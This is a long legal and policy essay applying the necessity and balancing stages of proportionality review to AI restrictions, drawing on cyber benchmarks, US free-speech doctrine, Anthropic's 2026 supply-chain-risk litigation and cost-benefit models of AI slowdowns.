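Mougan and colleagues then plot effectiveness against burden. Each evaluation method is a curve, because testers can run it with more or less burden, for instance by using more or fewer samples. Each point on the curve is one particular evaluation. An evaluation is necessary, for the level of effectiveness it reaches, if it lies on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other evaluation gives at least as much information with less burden. In the invented example above, suspension and vetted access are on the frontier, but monitoring alone is not.

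Their case study concerns an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three benchmarks:

- HonestCyberEval gives the model specific sections of code that contain flaws the testers have planted. Real attackers get no such help, so success is only weak evidence of danger. Failure is more informative, because a model that cannot exploit a flaw under these conditions is unlikely to manage a real attack. The benchmark is self-contained and cheap to run.
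- BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and covers a wider range of tasks, so testers can tell at which point a model fails. They have to set up and coordinate several systems, and running it costs more.
- CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws and tests the whole process from discovery to exploitation. The number of cases also makes its results statistically stronger. It appears to be the most expensive of the three.

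All three benchmarks pass the necessity test, because each offers some level of information that neither of the others can provide more cheaply. Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval and demand the costlier benchmarks only if there are signs of higher risk. That suggestion belongs to the balancing stage, since the necessity test eliminated none of the three. The case study is deliberately simplified. It ranks the benchmarks in words, without measured costs, so it shows how to make the comparison more than it establishes a result.

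### What carries over to restrictions on models

A regulator can use the same kind of frontier to compare restrictions, plotting each by the danger it removes and the burden it imposes. Each kind of restriction is again a curve, because it can be applied more or less strictly. For example, a developer could open vetted access to fifty companies or to fifty thousand. A regulator who compares suspension with only one version of vetted access may miss a better version.

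The four criteria describe a good measurement, so they don't apply to restrictions. An evaluation produces information, whereas a restriction is supposed to prevent harm, and its effect depends on how criminals respond. The evidence is also much harder to get. Researchers can run three benchmarks on the same model and compare the results, but they can't both suspend and release the same model to compare the number of attacks. The developer bears most of the burden of an evaluation, while a restriction also burdens the developer's customers.

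Starting with the mildest option is also riskier for restrictions than for benchmarks. Testers can follow a benchmark that is too easy with a harder one, but by the time a restriction proves too mild, someone may already have attacked a hospital. Starting with a mild restriction and tightening it later therefore suits a hosted model, which the developer can still withdraw, better than an open one.

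Evaluations can also serve as an alternative to a restriction. A regulator considering a ban on a model could instead require tests before release, and block the release only if the tests reveal a serious danger.

### When two measures count as equally effective

Mougan and colleagues concede that measurement alone cannot settle whether two evaluations are equally effective. One may be more realistic and another more reliable, and each result is uncertain. They propose that evaluators first agree on one metric for each dimension and take the uncertainty into account. Where the evidence is still incomplete or ambiguous, somebody has to make a normative judgment about whether the remaining differences matter for the risk in question. If the differences are negligible, the evaluations count as equally effective and only the least burdensome is necessary.

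Restrictions have the same problem. Suppose vetted access would prevent 95% of criminal hacking and 50% of foreign espionage, while stronger safeguards would prevent 93% and 50% at half the burden. On a strict reading of the necessity test, vetted access passes because it prevents two percentage points more hacking. With better data, a regulator could measure that gap more precisely but would still have to judge whether it matters, which depends on whether the extra break-ins would deface websites or shut down hospitals. If the safeguards instead prevented 80% of the hacking and 60% of the espionage, each measure would be more effective against one harm, and the regulator could not rank them without deciding how much each harm matters.

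This judgment can decide the case. In the example with three options, a regulator that treats five percentage points as negligible can call vetted access as effective as suspension, so suspension fails the necessity test. A regulator that thinks five points matter when the harm could be catastrophic will find that suspension passes. Both have applied the test correctly. Mougan and colleagues note that European courts leave regulators some discretion over complex technical assessments, so the courts would probably accept either answer if the regulator explained it.

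### Narrow tailoring in American constitutional law

American courts apply tests similar to the necessity stage when the government restricts certain constitutional rights. The strictest test, which applies to most laws that limit speech because of its content, requires the government to use the least restrictive means. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court upheld an order blocking a law that punished commercial websites for posting material harmful to minors. Filtering software might have protected children at least as well without restricting adults, and the government had to prove that it would not. This test is very close to the formal necessity test, and because the government bears the burden of proof, uncertain estimates count against the restriction.

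For rules that limit speech regardless of its content, such as noise limits, courts require only narrow tailoring, which means that the rule may not burden substantially more speech than necessary but need not be the least restrictive option. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court let New York make performers at a Central Park bandshell use the city's sound technician, even if milder ways to control the noise existed. The Court applied the test somewhat more strictly in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), where it struck down a 35-foot exclusion zone around abortion clinics in Massachusetts because the state had not seriously tried milder tools. It held that a government cannot justify such a restriction just by showing that it is easier than the alternatives.

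These protections help an AI developer only if the First Amendment, which protects speech, covers its model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people use the model to write, but not the weights. The case law is unsettled. In the 1990s a federal district court agreed with a researcher, Bernstein, that having to get a licence for his encryption program restrained his speech, but the case ended before it reached the Supreme Court.

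Mark and Scher, who favour restrictions on dangerous AI, expect courts to accept a licensing scheme for model releases if its procedures are sound. They expect much more trouble for a scheme that classifies AI research as secret, which courts would presume unconstitutional unless the government could demonstrate a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. If they are right about model weights, a developer whose model the government suspends may not be able to demand narrow tailoring at all. The developer would then depend on whatever comparison of alternatives a statute requires.

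### "Less intrusive measures" in the supply-chain litigation

Two procurement statutes do require a comparison with milder alternatives, and both were at issue in Anthropic's 2026 litigation with the Department of War (the Pentagon). That dispute, which is separate from the June order, concerned what the military and its contractors may use. Nobody told Anthropic to stop selling its models to the public.

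The Department of War wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to lift its contractual bans on two of them, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early March, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Both statutes required him to determine in writing that the action was necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" to reduce the risk.

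This wording differs from the formal test in ways that help both sides. The company benefits because a milder measure has only to "reduce" the risk, and the text does not say that it must do so as well as the restriction would. But officials can argue that an option is not "reasonably" available because it is slow or expensive.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) issued a preliminary injunction against the § 3252 designation on 26 March, partly because the department had not considered less intrusive measures. Judge Rita Lin struck the designation down on 27 August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, she found that Hegseth had repeated the words of the statute but that the record contained no discussion of an actual alternative. He had also sent six identical notices to congressional committees without the account of rejected alternatives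 that § 3252 requires. Lin called his statements "boilerplate" and inferred that he had asserted the finding without reasoning through it.

Lin also found that the department could have removed Claude through ordinary procurement, which Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with. Government lawyers replied that ordinary procurement would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. But the memo justifying the designation did not mention that concern, and the existing procurement rules already seemed to cover risky subcontractors. Lin ruled for Anthropic on other grounds as well, including unlawful retaliation for its public statements.

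Anthropic challenged the § 4713 designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, which reviews such decisions directly. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) listed four milder options open to the department: declining to award or renew contracts with the company, setting operational limits on particular missions, writing clauses to restrict sensitive uses by other contractors, or confining the exclusion to systems that might plausibly involve autonomous killing or domestic surveillance.

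The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found ample support for the department's view that Claude posed a risk, because Anthropic trains restrictions into the model and these had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. On milder measures, the majority accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over the delay, expense and uncertainty of reviewing Claude's uses system by system, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic had argued that the designation branded it a security threat. The judges replied that ending its contracts for the same stated reasons would have been just as damaging, and noted that the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion.

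Delay can be a sound reason to reject a milder measure, because the measure is less effective if the danger continues while officials examine each system. But the department allowed 180 days for removing Claude from its systems, which seems long enough for at least some review. Extra work for officials is a weaker reason. A tailored rule nearly always takes more work than a total ban, so a regulator who could rely on that reason would rarely have to choose vetted access over suspension. In *McCullen*, by contrast, the Supreme Court refused to let a state rely on convenience.

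Courts might not extend this reasoning to a ban on selling a model to the public. A government has much more freedom over what it buys than over what its citizens may use, and Anthropic accepted that the department may choose its contractors. The judges were also reluctant to interfere in wartime. On 8 April they had refused to pause the designation during the case, weighing the military's need for AI against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

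The two final rulings are compatible on what counts as a supply-chain risk because they apply different statutes. § 3252 covers only an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while § 4713 covers "any person" who might "manipulate" one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought that even § 4713 was aimed at threats such as foreign sabotage, not at an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The rulings are harder to reconcile on milder measures. Lin looked for evidence that Hegseth had considered specific alternatives, whereas the majority in Washington accepted a general reason for rejecting them.

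The § 4713 designation remains in force, so Anthropic's victory in California has not reopened defence work to Claude. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

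## Balancing: weighing what a restriction prevents against what it costs

A restriction can pass the necessity test and still impose a burden greater than the danger it removes. In the earlier example with invented figures, suspending a model removed 95% of the danger at a burden of 100, while vetted access removed 90% at a burden of 20, and both passed. Whether either is justified now depends on how large the danger was to begin with. Suppose the regulator can express the danger in the same units as the burden, and call the amount D. Vetted access is worth its burden if 0.9D is more than 20, so D must be above about 22. Suspension removes another 5% of the danger for an extra burden of 80, so it is worth choosing over vetted access only if D is above 1,600, about 70 times the threshold for vetted access.

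This is easy once danger and burden share a unit. Much of the dispute about balancing is over whether they can.

### What goes on each side

One side of the balance is the harm the restriction would prevent, such as deaths, break-ins or a loss of control over AI. Danger that would remain despite the restriction doesn't count.

The losses a restriction causes are more varied. Researchers lose a tool that might have helped them find a drug or check a proof, and hospital security teams lose a way to find flaws in their own software. If criminals exploit a flaw that defenders would have found with the model, the regulator should subtract the resulting harm from the harm the restriction prevents, and not also count it as a loss. When customers move to a competitor, the competitor gains part of the income the developer loses, so society loses only the difference in quality and the trouble of switching.

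The losses from limiting expression and research are harder to measure, because nobody knows what people would have written or discovered. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would restrict some AI research, concede that doing so is controversial and "normally a bad idea", but they think the restrictions are necessary to prevent the premature development of superintelligence.

A restriction can also change who holds power, by strengthening whoever controls access to the best models or by giving rival countries time to catch up. These effects are the most speculative and possibly the largest.

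### The cost of delay

Carlsmith begins with an idealised slowdown that every developer obeys and that governments start and stop sensibly. Even then, people would die waiting for the medicine that a safe superintelligence might bring, and civilisation would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He puts the average person's risk of death at 0.75% a year (about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people) and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both risks, he reckons another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

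A simplified calculation shows where such a range comes from. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if developers launch superintelligence now, Δ the amount by which a year of safety work would lower it, and d the chance that something else proves fatal during that year. Launching now succeeds with probability 1 − r, and waiting succeeds with probability (1 − d)(1 − r + Δ). Waiting is therefore better if

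Δ > d(1 − r) / (1 − d).

If r is 20%, a year's delay must lower it by about 0.6 percentage points to benefit the average living person, but by only 0.08 points to benefit civilisation. If r has fallen to 1% and another year's delay would halve it, that delay would benefit civilisation but not the average living person.

Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a slowdown would easily meet this condition, because researchers would solve the easiest safety problems first. He is less sure that a slowdown lasting decades would. He also criticises advocates who would keep a pause in place until there is something like a formal proof of safety, since people remain exposed to other dangers during the pause. If those dangers are growing, for instance because AI is making biological weapons easier to build, waiting does more harm.

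The philosopher Nick Bostrom is much more impatient. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today, of whom about 170,000 die every day. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once then increases life expectancy if

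(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. Any x below about 97% satisfies this. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would fall to about 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, but governments can usually wait a while instead. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay depends on how quickly safety improves. It is typically less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Discounting future years of life at 3% a year makes the best delay longer. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and said other important factors would affect the best timeline overall.

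The biggest omission is future generations, and Carlsmith calls leaving them out morally glaring. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis of what would be rational for humanity, found that risks of a few percent could be worth taking, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept higher risks. Carlsmith and Bostrom also use different death rates. Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years of life implies a 2.5% risk of death each year. In the example above, that rate would raise the required fall in risk from 0.6 to about 2 percentage points. Carlsmith's lower rate seems better for a short delay, because it is close to the share of people who die each year. Bostrom's rate would fit better over several decades, because today's population would age.

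Neither calculation helps much in evaluating a brief order against a single model. Taking one model offline for three weeks hardly delays superintelligence, so the main loss is the work its customers could not do.

### Concentrated power

Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power. He is fairly relaxed about ordinary domestic regulation, because the regulator need not control the technology. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise approve models without building them. He worries more about governments merging AI development into one project, or one country using military supremacy to stop everyone else.

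International restraint tends in that direction because no neutral body exists to approve new models. Suppose American developers had to show an international inspectorate that their next model was safe. The evidence might reveal their most valuable methods, and the US government would expect any inspector with ties to China to pass them on. Sharing everything would remove this problem, but the leading country would have to give up its lead.

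Longer restrictions also need more intrusive policing. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with 1% of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in about four and a half years. Preventing this would require watching researchers as well as data centres, and he finds this surveillance "extremely scary in itself". A ten-year pause may therefore impose far more than ten times the burden of a one-year pause.

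Restraint might also let authoritarian governments overtake democracies and, at worst, achieve permanent dominance. Carlsmith thinks that people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. But a race can also concentrate power in a company or a government, and a slowdown gives societies time to build checks against that. A restriction could therefore make concentrated power more or less likely, depending on its design. Carlsmith suggests expiry dates, transparency rules and dividing oversight among several bodies.

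The aviation comparison is less reassuring for limits on who may use a model. An official who approves a list of trusted users decides which companies and hospitals get the best defences, which is considerable power even in a purely domestic scheme. The Federal Aviation Administration does not decide which passengers may board a safe aircraft.

### Alexy's weight formula

Judges have long had to weigh goods as different as health and free speech. The legal theorist Robert Alexy (2003) argued in *On Balancing and Subsumption* that they can do so rationally. He drew his examples from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which found it obvious that the state could require health warnings on tobacco, because the warnings burdened producers only lightly and the health risks were great.

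A case about the satirical magazine *Titanic* was closer. The magazine had called a paraplegic army officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple", and a lower court had awarded him 12,000 marks. The constitutional court considered the award a serious interference with free expression. It found damages for the first insult disproportionate because it thought the insult, part of a running joke about surnames, did moderate harm at most. It let damages for the second stand because it considered the harm serious.

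Alexy generalised this kind of reasoning in a formula:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The top line describes the freedom that a measure restricts and the bottom line the interest that it protects. I is the intensity of the interference, which on the top line is how badly the restriction would damage the freedom, and on the bottom line how badly the protected interest would suffer without the restriction. A is how important each is apart from the case. I and A each take the value 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). R discounts for unreliable evidence and is 1 for certain, 1/2 for plausible and 1/4 for "not evidently false". The restriction is disproportionate if W is above 1 and passes if W is below 1.

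Suppose a regulator wants to suspend a model that might help a terrorist make a dangerous virus. The harm would be grave and the right to life is of the highest importance, but the only evidence that the model could help is one ambiguous test. The suspension would certainly impose a moderate burden on the freedom to do business and research, which has moderate importance in the abstract.

| | Intensity | Abstract importance | Reliability | Product |
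|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of the suspension | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Harm it would prevent | 4 | 4 | 1/4 | 4 |

W is exactly 1, which is a tie. Alexy concludes that balancing does not settle such a case, so the legislature has discretion. A constitutional court should therefore uphold the suspension, but it should also uphold a decision to leave the model available. As *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* explains, a measure is disproportionate only if its burden outweighs its benefit, so it passes when the two are equal. Alexy's reading of the German court's cannabis ruling fits this. The court upheld the ban although it was only plausible that the ban was necessary. On Alexy's figures, even if the harm to public health was serious, the ban could survive only if its burden on liberty was at most moderate, and a moderate burden would produce a tie.

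Small changes can break the tie. If another test made the danger plausible, W would fall to 1/2 and the suspension would pass. If the burden became serious, W would rise to 2 and the suspension would fail. The tie also depends on the choice of numbers. With grades of 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 4, the harm would come to 2.25 against a burden of 4, and the suspension would fail. Alexy prefers doubling because he thinks a right resists interference more and more strongly as the interference deepens. He also stresses that the numbers only illustrate judgments and that these things cannot be measured in law on a continuous scale.

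The formula has two further weaknesses when applied to AI. With three grades, an attack that kills fifty people and the extinction of humanity may both count as "serious". Alexy allows a finer scale of nine grades, from 1 to 256, but then the most extreme harms could outweigh almost any burden even on the weakest evidence. The formula also has no separate variable for probability. If scientists had excellent evidence that a disaster had a one-in-a-million chance of happening, R would be 1 because the evidence is reliable, even though the disaster would almost certainly not occur. The regulator would have to lower the intensity to reflect the low probability, and the formula provides no rule for doing so.

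*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo et al., 2025) develops a version of balancing for the EU AI Act that doesn't use numbers. It ranks the competing rights separately for each situation. For example, police might justify facial recognition in public places if it reduces crime, no less intrusive method is available, and audits guard against bias. If new data then reveal systematic bias, the justification fails, and the police must change the system or stop using it. The decision-maker also states a rule for later cases. For a suspended model, the rule might be that the suspension ends once a freely available model can do the same thing. This approach gives up the formula's precision, though much of that precision was illusory.

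### Cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis measures a restriction's benefits and costs in money and favours the restriction if the expected benefits exceed the costs. For each harm, the expected benefit is the loss it would cause multiplied by how much the restriction lowers its probability. This works reasonably well for common harms such as ransomware attacks, because analysts can roughly estimate their frequency and cost from past attacks.

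Even the size of the loss from a catastrophe is hard to estimate. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts the cost of a shutdown followed by decades of economic dislocation at $16.7 trillion, which it describes as very conservative. It bases this figure on the fall in world output in the first three years of the Great Depression. For human extinction, it draws on a figure of $600 trillion from the American judge Richard Posner. That is $75,000 for each of 8 billion people, whereas US agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million per person, the total would be more than a hundred times as high, even without counting future generations.

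The probability is usually even less certain. Suppose a licensing scheme costs $20 billion a year. It breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of the $16.7 trillion loss by about 0.12 percentage points. If one expert thinks it would lower the probability by 0.01 points and another thinks 1 point, the expected benefit is $1.7 billion a year on the first estimate and $167 billion on the second. There is no record of past catastrophes to check either estimate against.

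*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) explains how a company could exploit such uncertainty. An analyst who relies only on observed frequencies may assign a probability of zero to a harm that nobody has recorded, so a company can benefit from collecting little data. The estimate also depends on which event the analyst assesses. If each conversation with a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing serious harm, a single conversation looks safe, but at least one such harm is almost certain over ten billion independent conversations.

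They also point out that the expected risk of an extreme harm can be small if its probability is low enough, so a regulator might classify the system as minimal risk. The opposite problem arises if analysts place no limit on the size of the loss. A tiny probability of extinction, multiplied by all the people who might ever live, can then justify nearly any restriction.

For the AI Act, Gasiola and colleagues propose comparing the expected risk without regulation, the benefits of the system's intended purpose, how much regulation would reduce the risk, and the cost of regulation to providers, users and regulators. The regulator would pick the lowest risk class that keeps the result acceptable. They also propose that the regulator first sort systems by how severe the harm could be, then consider probability only for the most severe. This saves effort and makes it harder to dismiss a possible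 catastrophe by guessing that it is unlikely, but the regulator still has to estimate probabilities for the most severe harms, where doing so is hardest.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models AI development under a rule that caps the monthly risk of losing control of AI and delays each stage of development by at most 12 months. The model does not assign a value to the harm from a catastrophe. Under one policy that satisfies the rule, a company first puts all its computing into safety research, then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken. Because its computing has kept growing, this path takes a smaller share of it than it would have without the delay, and the company uses the rest for safety.

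The numbers come from a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Developing at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The policy reduces that risk to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two. The 8% figure is for the case where safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to keep both promises. If safety research is as productive as in the scenario, customers would lose only 4.1% of the five-year value under a policy that starts with seven and a half months of safety work. Better evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore be valuable in itself.

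Gan reports risk and lost services separately and does not convert one into the other. With these figures, hardly anyone would need an exact conversion. The policy lowers the risk of catastrophe by 67 percentage points and gives up 13% of five years' AI services, so a simple expected-value comparison favors it if the catastrophe is at least a fifth as bad as losing all AI services for five years. If the initial risk were 1% instead of 75%, and the policy reduced it by the same proportion with the same loss of services, the catastrophe would have to be about 15 times as bad as losing all services for five years. Many people would still accept the policy, but the case for it would be weaker, and the 75% is a judgment that nobody can check against experience. The calculation also leaves out free expression and the power of whoever enforces the rule.

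### The precautionary principle

When nobody can estimate the probability of a harm, governments often appeal to the precautionary principle. Its loosest form, "better safe than sorry," gives no guidance when both choices are risky. Suspending a model that finds software flaws could prevent attacks, but it could also leave hospitals with software flaws they would otherwise have repaired.

The European Commission set out a more demanding version in its February 2000 *Communication on the precautionary principle*. Under it, a government may act if a scientific evaluation has identified potentially dangerous effects but cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. The measure must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, meaning the remaining risk that a society or its regulator decides to accept. The Commission noted that governments can rarely reduce risk to zero, and that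 a total ban may not always be proportionate, although it is sometimes the only possible response.

The government must also treat comparable situations alike and keep the measure consistent with its measures in similar fields. If it suspends one company's model, it has to explain why an equally capable model from another company remains available. It must examine the benefits and drawbacks of acting and of not acting, with an economic analysis where feasible, though health may take priority over economic considerations. The measure is provisional, so the government has to review it as scientific knowledge improves and decide who is responsible for producing the missing evidence.

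Precaution in this form is a way of balancing under uncertainty, and a government must still weigh a restriction's downsides. It rules out incomplete science as an argument against a restriction, but other arguments still apply. It includes no standard for how strong the initial evidence of danger must be.

Scher and colleagues propose their low cap on training as a precaution, because nobody knows where the catastrophic threshold lies and they would rather not risk overshooting it. Their case for acting under uncertainty fits the Commission's approach, but proportionality is harder to show, because the same uncertainty makes it difficult to say that a cap ten times higher would be too dangerous. Scher and colleagues do accept that leaders should weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might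 also be too short.

AI restrictions would need frequent review. Chinese developers trail by only about seven months on average, so a restriction reviewed once a year could stay in force for months after they had matched the capability.

### Goods without a common scale

All three methods face the objection that the goods being weighed share no common scale, a problem philosophers call incommensurability. The American judge Antonin Scalia compared balancing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. A regulator can count deaths and lost revenue, but no measurement determines how many avoided break-ins are worth one researcher's freedom to publish.

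The legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis made this objection in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009). He argued that the language of weights makes judges look neutral and hides the moral choices they are making. He also thought that balancing weakens rights, because a right treated as just one more interest loses whenever enough people want something else. He criticised the European Court of Human Rights, for example, for allowing Austria to seize a film that offended Catholics, because he thought such offence should not count as a reason for censorship at all.

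Grégoire Webber, in *The Negotiable Constitution* (2009), objected that balancing makes every right provisional, because nobody knows what a right protects until a court has weighed it. He argued that legislatures should define what each right covers, and that the right should then hold without further weighing.

The worry that balancing weakens rights is especially serious for AI. Estimates of the harm from a catastrophe have no obvious upper limit, so a government allowed to weigh them against the freedom to publish research can always find one large enough to justify restricting it.

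Alexy argues that judges can weigh incommensurable goods by comparing how much each matters from the point of view of the constitution, rather than comparing the goods directly. They use a rough scale such as light, moderate and serious. This works best where the parties share a constitution. Two countries negotiating a limit on AI do not share one, and few constitutions indicate how much a technological lead over a rival is worth.

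Money can provide a common scale for some rights but not all. Gasiola and colleagues note that an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data abroad. But when assessing the AI Act's likely effects, the Commission had said it could not express the effects on fundamental rights in money. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking interferences by severity instead. A ranking can show which of two interferences is worse, but not how many small burdens equal a large one, which matters when a restriction slightly inconveniences millions of people.

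Kai Möller's *Proportionality: Challenging the Critics* (2012) distinguishes adding up interests as if they were quantities from balancing as reasoning, which means working out which consideration should prevail and giving moral reasons for the answer. The objection about scales applies to adding up interests but not to balancing as reasoning, which needs no common unit. Balancing as reasoning also leaves judges free to say that some interests should not count or that a particular right must prevail, so Tsakyrakis could make his argument about the Austrian film within the balancing stage.

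This seems right as a defence of balancing, since governments choose between incommensurable goods every time they set a budget. But it makes the test less of a constraint, because if balancing is moral reasoning, two careful regulators can reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and no formula will show which is mistaken. Courts and the public can still check the reasoning if the regulator reports deaths prevented, months of delay and researchers excluded as separate figures, as Gan does with risk and lost services, and explains why it accepts the trade-off.

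## Arguments for and against keeping necessity and balancing separate

If balancing is a form of moral reasoning, a regulator could balance in a separate stage, after searching for milder measures, or could weigh every option at once. Defenders of separate stages worry that officials will otherwise pass off value judgments as facts. Critics point out that a regulator who works through the stages one at a time can approve a measure that is clearly worse than an available alternative.

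### Grimm on Canada and Germany

In *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence* (2007), Dieter Grimm, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, argued for separate stages by comparing his old court with the Supreme Court of Canada. He observed that the two courts use nearly the same test but strike laws down at different stages. In Canada, most laws that fail do so at the necessity stage, which Canadian judges call minimal impairment, and at the balancing stage the judges mostly summarise what they have already said. In Germany, the vast majority of failures come at balancing.

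Grimm suspects that Canadian judges avoid balancing because it looks like politics. They still have to make value judgments, and he thinks they make them under necessity. At that stage, a judge should need to decide only whether another measure would achieve the aim as well while burdening the right less. But in *Keegstra*, a 1990 case about the crime of promoting hatred, both the chief justice and a dissenting colleague discussed much more than that. In other cases the court has found that a law "does not unduly restrict" a right, which is the language of balancing. In Grimm's view, judges who do this risk deceiving themselves, because they are weighing values "under the guise of a seemingly value-neutral category".

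The same thing could easily happen with AI. An official might report, as if it were a purely technical finding, that no milder measure would protect hospitals as well as suspending a model. But if vetted access would remove 90% of the danger and suspension 95%, the official has also decided that the extra five percentage points matter more than everything the users lose. Opponents may then dispute the 90% figure, because the report doesn't mention that decision. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in the supply-chain case has this problem to a small degree. The majority let the Pentagon reject milder measures partly because of their expense, but how much a government should spend to spare a company is a question for balancing.

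Grimm also argues that necessity cannot replace balancing. He imagines a law that lets the police shoot someone dead if nothing else will stop him from destroying property. Protecting property is a legitimate aim, shooting achieves it, and by assumption nothing milder would. The law passes every stage before balancing, so a court that skipped balancing would have to uphold it.

A recent proposal about AI agents has a similar gap. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that online platforms should restrict a user's AI agent only to address concrete harms, and only by the least restrictive means. Taken alone, this principle would permit a platform to block every agent if that were the only way to prevent a trivial harm. They do not claim to have balanced all the relevant considerations, so their proposal is compatible with adding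 a balancing stage.

Some critics fear that balancing turns judges into politicians. Grimm replies that the danger is manageable if judges specify exactly what they are weighing on each side. A rule seldom affects a whole right or fully protects a good. A regulator considering whether to suspend a model should therefore weigh certain customers' loss of that model for some months against the attacks the suspension would prevent, rather than "free enterprise" against "human life".

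He admits that he would need to know the Canadian cases better to say definitively whether the order of the stages matters there. But he concludes that mixing the stages lets considerations in unnoticed and makes decisions more arbitrary and less predictable.

### What separate stages make possible

If necessity and balancing are separate, people with different knowledge can answer each question. In *Beit Sourik Village Council v. Government of Israel* (2004), the Supreme Court of Israel reviewed the route of about 40 kilometres of the separation fence in the West Bank. The military commander wanted one section to take in Jebel Muktam, a mountain that overlooks a main road. A group of former senior officers proposed another route, under which the Palestinian villages would have lost much less of their farmland. The judges said they were not experts in military affairs and accepted the commander's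 opinion that his route was safer. But they held that whether the harm to the villagers was proportionate was a legal question, on which the court was the expert.

People who test AI models can estimate how many attacks vetted access would stop, but this gives them no special authority on how much lost research a society should accept. Judges can also review forecasts and value judgments with different degrees of strictness. According to Grimm, when a German law depends on a prediction, the constitutional court may look only for evident errors or examine the prediction closely, depending partly on how reliable the available facts are and how much is at stake. Legislatures also separate the two questions, for example in statutes that forbid officials to consider costs at one stage.

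Keeping the stages separate can also let a court or regulator reject a poorly justified measure before it has to put a value on a life. A German hunting law once required falconers to pass a shooting test. The constitutional court found this unsuitable because falconers do not hunt with guns, so it did not need to do any balancing. In the earlier example with three measures, a regulator can likewise reject monitoring alone in favour of vetted access, whatever value it puts on preventing an attack.

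An Israel Democracy Institute comparison of practice in several countries found that South African judges apply the tests in no fixed order and may move on to a later test even if a measure has not passed the earlier ones. This lets them go straight to the most important issue, but a government may then argue at length about a measure's benefits before anyone has checked that it works.

Separating the two questions also makes review easier. If a regulator announces only that a suspension was justified overall, a court cannot tell whether the regulator overestimated the attacks, overlooked vetted access as an alternative, or gave too little weight to lost research. The first mistake calls for better tests, the second for a search for alternatives, and the third for a new decision on the same evidence. In Anthropic's California case, the judge could identify the gap because the statute required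 a separate finding on less intrusive measures.

A regulator can keep all of these advantages and still consider the alternatives after the necessity stage. It can record a separate answer to each question, then compare all the options at the end.

### How a staged test can approve the worse option

Suppose criminals using the unrestricted model in the earlier example would cause an expected harm of 200, in the same units as the burden. The three invented measures then compare as follows.

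| Measure | Harm prevented | Burden | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 190 | 100 | 90 |
| Vetted access | 180 | 20 | 160 |
| Monitoring alone | 120 | 25 | 95 |
| No restriction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A regulator that has proposed suspension now applies the stages in turn. Suspension is suitable and, as before, passes the necessity test. At the balancing stage, the regulator compares it with doing nothing and finds that it prevents harm of 190 at a cost of 100. Suspension therefore passes every stage, with a net benefit of 90.

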